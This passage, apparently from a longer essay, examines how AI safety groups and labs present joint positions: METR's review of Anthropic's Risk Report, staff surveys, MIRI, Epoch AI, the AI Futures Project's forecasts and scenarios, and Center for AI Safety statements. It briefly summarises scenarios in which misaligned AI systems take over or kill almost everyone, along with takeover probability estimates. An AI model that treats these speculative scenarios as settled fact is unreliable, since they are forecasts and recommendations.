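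Even a published disagreement can become harder to notice. METR wrote two versions of its review of the Risk Report, one of the existing text and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. In the original, METR lists the miscounted survey answer as a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. The updated summary lists no such problems, and only a footnote and an appendix explain why. This is fair to Anthropic, which was expected to correct the mistake, and METR recommends that people read the original. But someone who read only the updated summary would miss that part of the dispute.

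METR explains that Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review and, while the process was still experimental, veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions and let METR publish a verdict that its evidence was inadequate. It had also allowed METR to mention publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if nothing had appeared. That made the veto harder to use, though a reviewer who knows about a veto may still soften some of the wording. The participants in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers several companies, had no right to approve the text.

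### Rules for minority views

Anthropic collects staff criticism but does not have to publish it. Its framework also lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an independent review of a Risk Report. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not requested one for the August report.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns an internal Safety Advisory Group to review risk assessments and make recommendations to the company's leaders, who can also decide without the group. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework gives internal councils a similar reviewing role. Neither framework appears to require the company to publish a minority opinion or disclose that one existed.

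### What anonymity changes

The surveys differ in who could find out how a particular person answered. Bensinger removed people's names before publishing their replies, so he knew who had written at least some of them. He also suspected that respondents might have been influenced by knowing his views. Schuett and colleagues collected names separately from opinions and withheld the demographic data so that nobody could work out who had said what.

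Anthropic knew who had given the five higher answers, because it wrote to them. Those employees had to explain to their company, which was about to release the model, why they rated it more highly than most of their colleagues did. They may have felt comfortable doing so, but anyone unsure would have found it easier to agree that they had misunderstood the question. All five either agreed that they had, became more pessimistic or gave no direct answer.

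An anonymous survey would have removed this pressure, but Anthropic could not have discovered that people were answering different questions, which seems to have been a real problem. An outside organization such as METR could have avoided both problems by keeping the names confidential and following up with everyone who replied, including the 11 who thought replacement unlikely.

Removing names protects people less when few take part. If only one of the 16 participants worked on infrastructure and mentioned it in a comment, most of their team could tell who wrote it. A survey of several hundred employees would protect anonymity better and give a more precise result. Anthropic could have an outsider ask everyone who sees a Risk Report before release whether they agree with its conclusion, and publish the count.

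## How AI safety organizations state joint positions

Many AI safety nonprofits are so small that they could survey their entire staff in an afternoon. The AI Futures Project, for example, lists seven people on its core team. But outsiders mostly see what these groups publish, and the groups have reasons to sound united or moderate. They depend on donations and grants, they need allies to get laws passed, and few people would listen to them if they lost their reputation for careful work.

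### A house view at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has one of the most plainly stated positions in the field. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, it says its objective is to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that "nothing less than this" will stop misaligned AI from destroying humanity. MIRI had been known mainly for its technical work, but in January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

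Some of the staff did not fit the new plan, and MIRI wrote in its June 2024 newsletter that "parting ways made the most sense." A commenter on LessWrong took this to mean researchers such as Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions and think about itself. The commenter was surprised, because the point of a pause is to use the extra time, and this research seemed a good way to use it. If the commenter's reading is right, the split was over what MIRI should fund, and the people who left could have supported a shutdown as strongly as those who stayed.

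MIRI's current staff either stayed after it adopted this goal or joined knowing about it, so its official position is probably close to the internal consensus. That position still covers a range of opinion, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 60 percent and someone who puts it at 99 percent could both work toward a shutdown. Staff also sometimes write on their own behalf. One who recommended a strategy to the leading AI companies noted that colleagues had commented on the text, but that it wasn't meant to represent anyone else's view.

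They can also disagree about how to make the case. *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* is by a new member of MIRI's communications team who previously worked in public education. The writer was disappointed by how little MIRI had published in six months and attributed this to its very high internal standards, which the whole team was struggling to meet. The writer accepted the reason for those standards ("Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not") but wanted livelier texts, and reported that nobody had stopped them from pushing for that.

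MIRI describes candid communication as a good default and as a way to make unfamiliar ideas acceptable in public debate. A group with that policy gives outsiders a clear idea of what it wants, which most company posts don't. But outsiders still can't tell from its "we believe" how many staff would have chosen the same words.

### Signed opinions at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing power, data and AI performance, leaves opinions to individual authors. Its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, carries a notice that posts reflect their authors' views and "are not necessarily endorsed by Epoch as a whole." The notice contrasts these posts with Epoch's formal reports and papers, which suggests that the institute endorses those. But a report on the growth of computing power doesn't show whether its authors welcome or fear that growth.

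Epoch started the newsletter Gradient Updates in December 2024, with Ege Erdil as its leader and main writer (Erdil, 2024, *Announcing Gradient Updates*). In April 2025, Erdil left with Matthew Barnett and Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu to start Mechanize. The company wants to automate all work and builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can practice office jobs.

The news upset people who had thought of Epoch as an ally. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the announcement looked like approximate confirmation that Epoch's research was feeding directly into work on more capable AI. At least three senior people at Epoch were keen to speed up a large part of AI progress, though many outsiders had evidently assumed that people who measured it so carefully must be worried about it.

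Anyone who had followed the signed posts would have been less surprised. A few weeks before the announcement, Erdil and Barnett had argued in the newsletter that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary jobs across the economy rather than from research and development, which is close to the business case for Mechanize. The disclaimer was accurate and useful here because it pointed readers to the names on a post.

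The departure of three people from Epoch shows how widely opinions there ranged, but not how many people held the views at either end. The range probably narrowed after they left. A disclaimer, like an official "we," doesn't show how many colleagues agree, since a post that the institute doesn't endorse may have the support of all of them or none.

### Whose date was 2027?

The AI Futures Project publishes its members' individual estimates alongside its joint texts. Its best-known work is the story *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). AI systems take over programming at a leading company in early 2027, then improve themselves so fast that within about a year they far surpass the best humans at every intellectual task. In one ending they kill almost everybody, and in the other the company slows down for a few months and is lucky enough to avoid that outcome.

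Readers could easily assume that the five authors expected AGI in 2027. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have since compiled their past forecasts in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table gives their medians, the dates by which each thought AGI was 50 percent likely to exist.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when work on the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
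| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When they started writing, the two men were 11 years apart. By publication the gap was three years, and neither median was 2027.

Some of this convergence came from argument. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 mainly because of an analysis that Lifland and a colleague had been developing. Lifland moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 for reasons he has largely forgotten, but he thinks one was "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines." The same thing must happen in many small organizations, where people who spend a year writing a joint position may come to agree with it partly because of the time they spent with each other.

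Lifland explained the choice of 2027 in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The scenario's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began. His median had moved later by the time they published, but shifting the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, and the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

The most likely year for an event can be well before the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent later or never. The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 percent, and the forecaster thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their scenario,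 AI 2027, explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer."

### Why nobody expects the whole story

The date was only one of many choices, and a detailed story is less likely than any of its parts. If a scenario contains six independent details and its author thinks each is 70 percent likely, the chance that all six happen is about 12 percent. Some of the details in *AI 2027* were much less likely than 70 percent. *AI 2027* had to specify what goals the misaligned AI systems would end up with, and Lifland recalls giving the chosen goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

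Always picking the most likely event wouldn't fix this either. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something very strange happens. In any given month, it probably won't happen, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is about 67 percent, so a story without any would be less realistic. Lifland thinks the story should perhaps have included more strange events, though that would have given critics more to mock.

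When several authors write a text together, it can end up further from what any of them believes. If three authors settle three plot points by majority vote and each doubts a different one, all three points go into the story. As in the discursive dilemma, none of the three authors then expects the whole story to come true.

Lifland defends the method by saying that the authors tried to get the most important things right, such as the timing, whether the AI systems would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved, and accepted that many specifics would be wrong. They wrote the second ending partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were. Readers can therefore treat the outline as a rough joint judgment, but should not attribute a particular plot point to a particular author.

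### Three forecasts from one small team

By August 2026 the project was publishing its members' forecasts side by side. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) predict when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone comes before AGI, so the dates aren't comparable with those in the earlier table. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

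| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three agree that it could happen very soon, since their early dates are within five months of one another. They disagree about how long it might take if it doesn't happen soon. Kokotajlo is 90 percent confident that it will have happened by April 2030, but Lifland thinks the chance by then is only slightly better than even, and their late dates are 40 years apart.

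The project's common position is that AGI might arrive soon and that people should prepare for it. This is the part of the forecasts on which the three agree. A reader who saw only this position would probably assume the three had much the same expectations.

Even these forecasts aren't fully independent. One of Kokotajlo's inputs is how quickly AI's boost to programmers is growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that it was doubling about every three and a half months, but he used five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Learning from colleagues is sensible, but it makes three similar forecasts from one team weaker evidence than three from strangers.

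### A plan its authors consider unlikely

In July 2026 the project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040* (also called Plan A), by six authors including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Greenblatt. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040, with public research and inspections of data centers. The authors describe it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction," so none of them expects the date in the title. In the launch post, the project adds that superintelligence would have arrived in the scenario in 2030 without government action. Even that date isn't quite Kokotajlo's own view, since he told 80,000 Hours, for *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the real world would probably move a bit faster than the story's early years.

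A supplement lists each author's guess about which of five courses the US will take: the deal, sabotage of Chinese AI projects, a brief slowdown that uses up the American lead, an all-out race, or a complete shutdown. According to 80,000 Hours, the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent even if governments adopted Plan A.

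These numbers make it clear that the six authors are recommending something they don't expect to happen. Without them, the authors would look like optimists because their story ends happily. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt wrote when the plan came out that it "isn't likely to happen," but that pushing for something like it seemed worthwhile.

Differences between co-authors' individual estimates don't always show disagreement, though. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under "Plan A" and at 75 percent under "Plan E," which involves almost no effort on safety. His 7 percent isn't directly comparable with Kokotajlo's 15 percent, because Greenblatt's plans predate *AI 2040* and he defined them differently, and because a takeover is only one kind of catastrophe.

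Separate estimates are also easier to update than a joint text. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo revised his probabilities for the five courses the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, and became more hopeful. Kokotajlo added that these were only his guesses and that the other authors' guesses were somewhat different. Changing the scenario would have required six people to agree on new text.

A list of authors may leave out people who helped with a document or who agree with it. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote some of Plan A, but he is not listed as an author of Plan A. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, he explains that he contributed less this time and that staying off the list gave him "more latitude to discuss it the way I like with less PR blowback." He adds that the post is only his opinion. Outsiders who compared the two lists might have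 guessed that he had fallen out with the project, but he was promoting its plan.

The project and MIRI also disagree about what to recommend. Soares, who had thought the July employee letter too soft, called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had ever seen. But he doubted it would work as written, because people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thought the plan was most likely to succeed by producing evidence that persuaded leaders to shut down development. The project is sympathetic to a shutdown but expects such an agreement to be unstable.

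### Two statements from the Center for AI Safety

People who disagree strongly can still sign the same statement if it is short enough. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

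The organizers deliberately kept the statement to one sentence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* that they hadn't wanted to dilute the message with a long list of interventions. The sentence contains no probability, date or policy. Someone could sign it while believing the risk was 1 percent or 90 percent, and could respond by closing a laboratory or by trying to build the technology before somebody worse did. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both signed it and continued to develop AI.

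Before the statement appeared, many people thought of extinction from AI as a fringe concern. The statement showed that a great many people, including serious researchers and executives, thought the danger deserved attention, but it showed almost nothing about what they wanted done.

On November 18, 2026, a second statement organized by the center called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." It criticized Anthropic for warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Anthropic's Amodei had signed the center's first statement. According to The Next Web, the signers of the second ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The center had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

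The newer statement is more specific, since it names a company and judges it, but its signers may have less in common than those of 2023. A safety researcher presumably objects to Anthropic's racing, while an accelerationist may object to its warnings, or to the regulation it has asked for because of them. Both can agree that the company's words and conduct don't match, but they would disagree about which it should change.

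The organizers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. An accelerationist is unlikely to object to that decision, so the signers may not share all of the organizers' reasons.

Signing was also riskier for some people than for others. Safety researchers often work with Anthropic or might want a job there, so signing could hurt their prospects, and those who didn't sign may have kept quiet for practical reasons. Accelerationists who already disliked the company risked very little. The total number of signatures combines both groups, so it is a poor measure of what AI safety researchers think of Anthropic.

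### The price of printing everyone's view

Joint texts reach more people than tables of estimates. According to 80,000 Hours, millions of people, including Vice President Vance, read *AI 2027*. A document whose main finding was that one author estimated 2028 and another 2031 would probably not have reached a vice president. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more pressing than an abstract argument and is easier to read to the end.

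The medians got much less attention, and journalists later misread them. When the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity." The project complained that *The Guardian* and several other outlets had compared the old modal year with newer medians, which exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years. Some outlets had also mistaken the forecast on the project's website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's.

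The project accepted part of the blame, because it hadn't reported its medians very prominently. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated," but a blog subtitle could not draw as much attention as a year in the title. Richard Ngo, who helped critique Plan A before publication, suggested removing the dates so that people would concentrate on the details. Mowshowitz thought critics would then have mocked the authors for omitting the dates.

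Mowshowitz also expects that most people who discuss a plan will never read it and will reduce it to a few phrases. Axios summarized Plan A as a prescription to "slow everything down," although the economy in the scenario grows faster than any in history. The project also simplifies its own work. *AI 2027* presents itself as one of many possible futures, but *AI 2040* opens by stating that the earlier scenario "predicted" either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

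Opponents can also quote an honest estimate against the group. A lobbyist trying to block Plan A could simply repeat Greenblatt's remark that it isn't likely to happen, and a donor might reasonably ask why anyone should pay to promote a plan with a 5 percent chance. Kokotajlo, quoted by Mowshowitz, answers that it is still good to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. That position is respectable for a research group but harder to hold for a campaign that needs votes in Congress next month.

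Some organizations have decided that this kind of openness isn't worth the trouble. In 2017 Karnofsky, who then ran the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* that he saw greater drawbacks and fewer benefits in informal public debate than he once had. No major funder or evaluator in AI safety seems to have published full rules on who approves its public positions or what happens when staff object.

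METR guards against outside pressure by disclosing when a company can redact or veto its reviews. But readers of its critical review of Anthropic's February Risk Report could not tell whether all of METR's reviewers agreed with the verdict.
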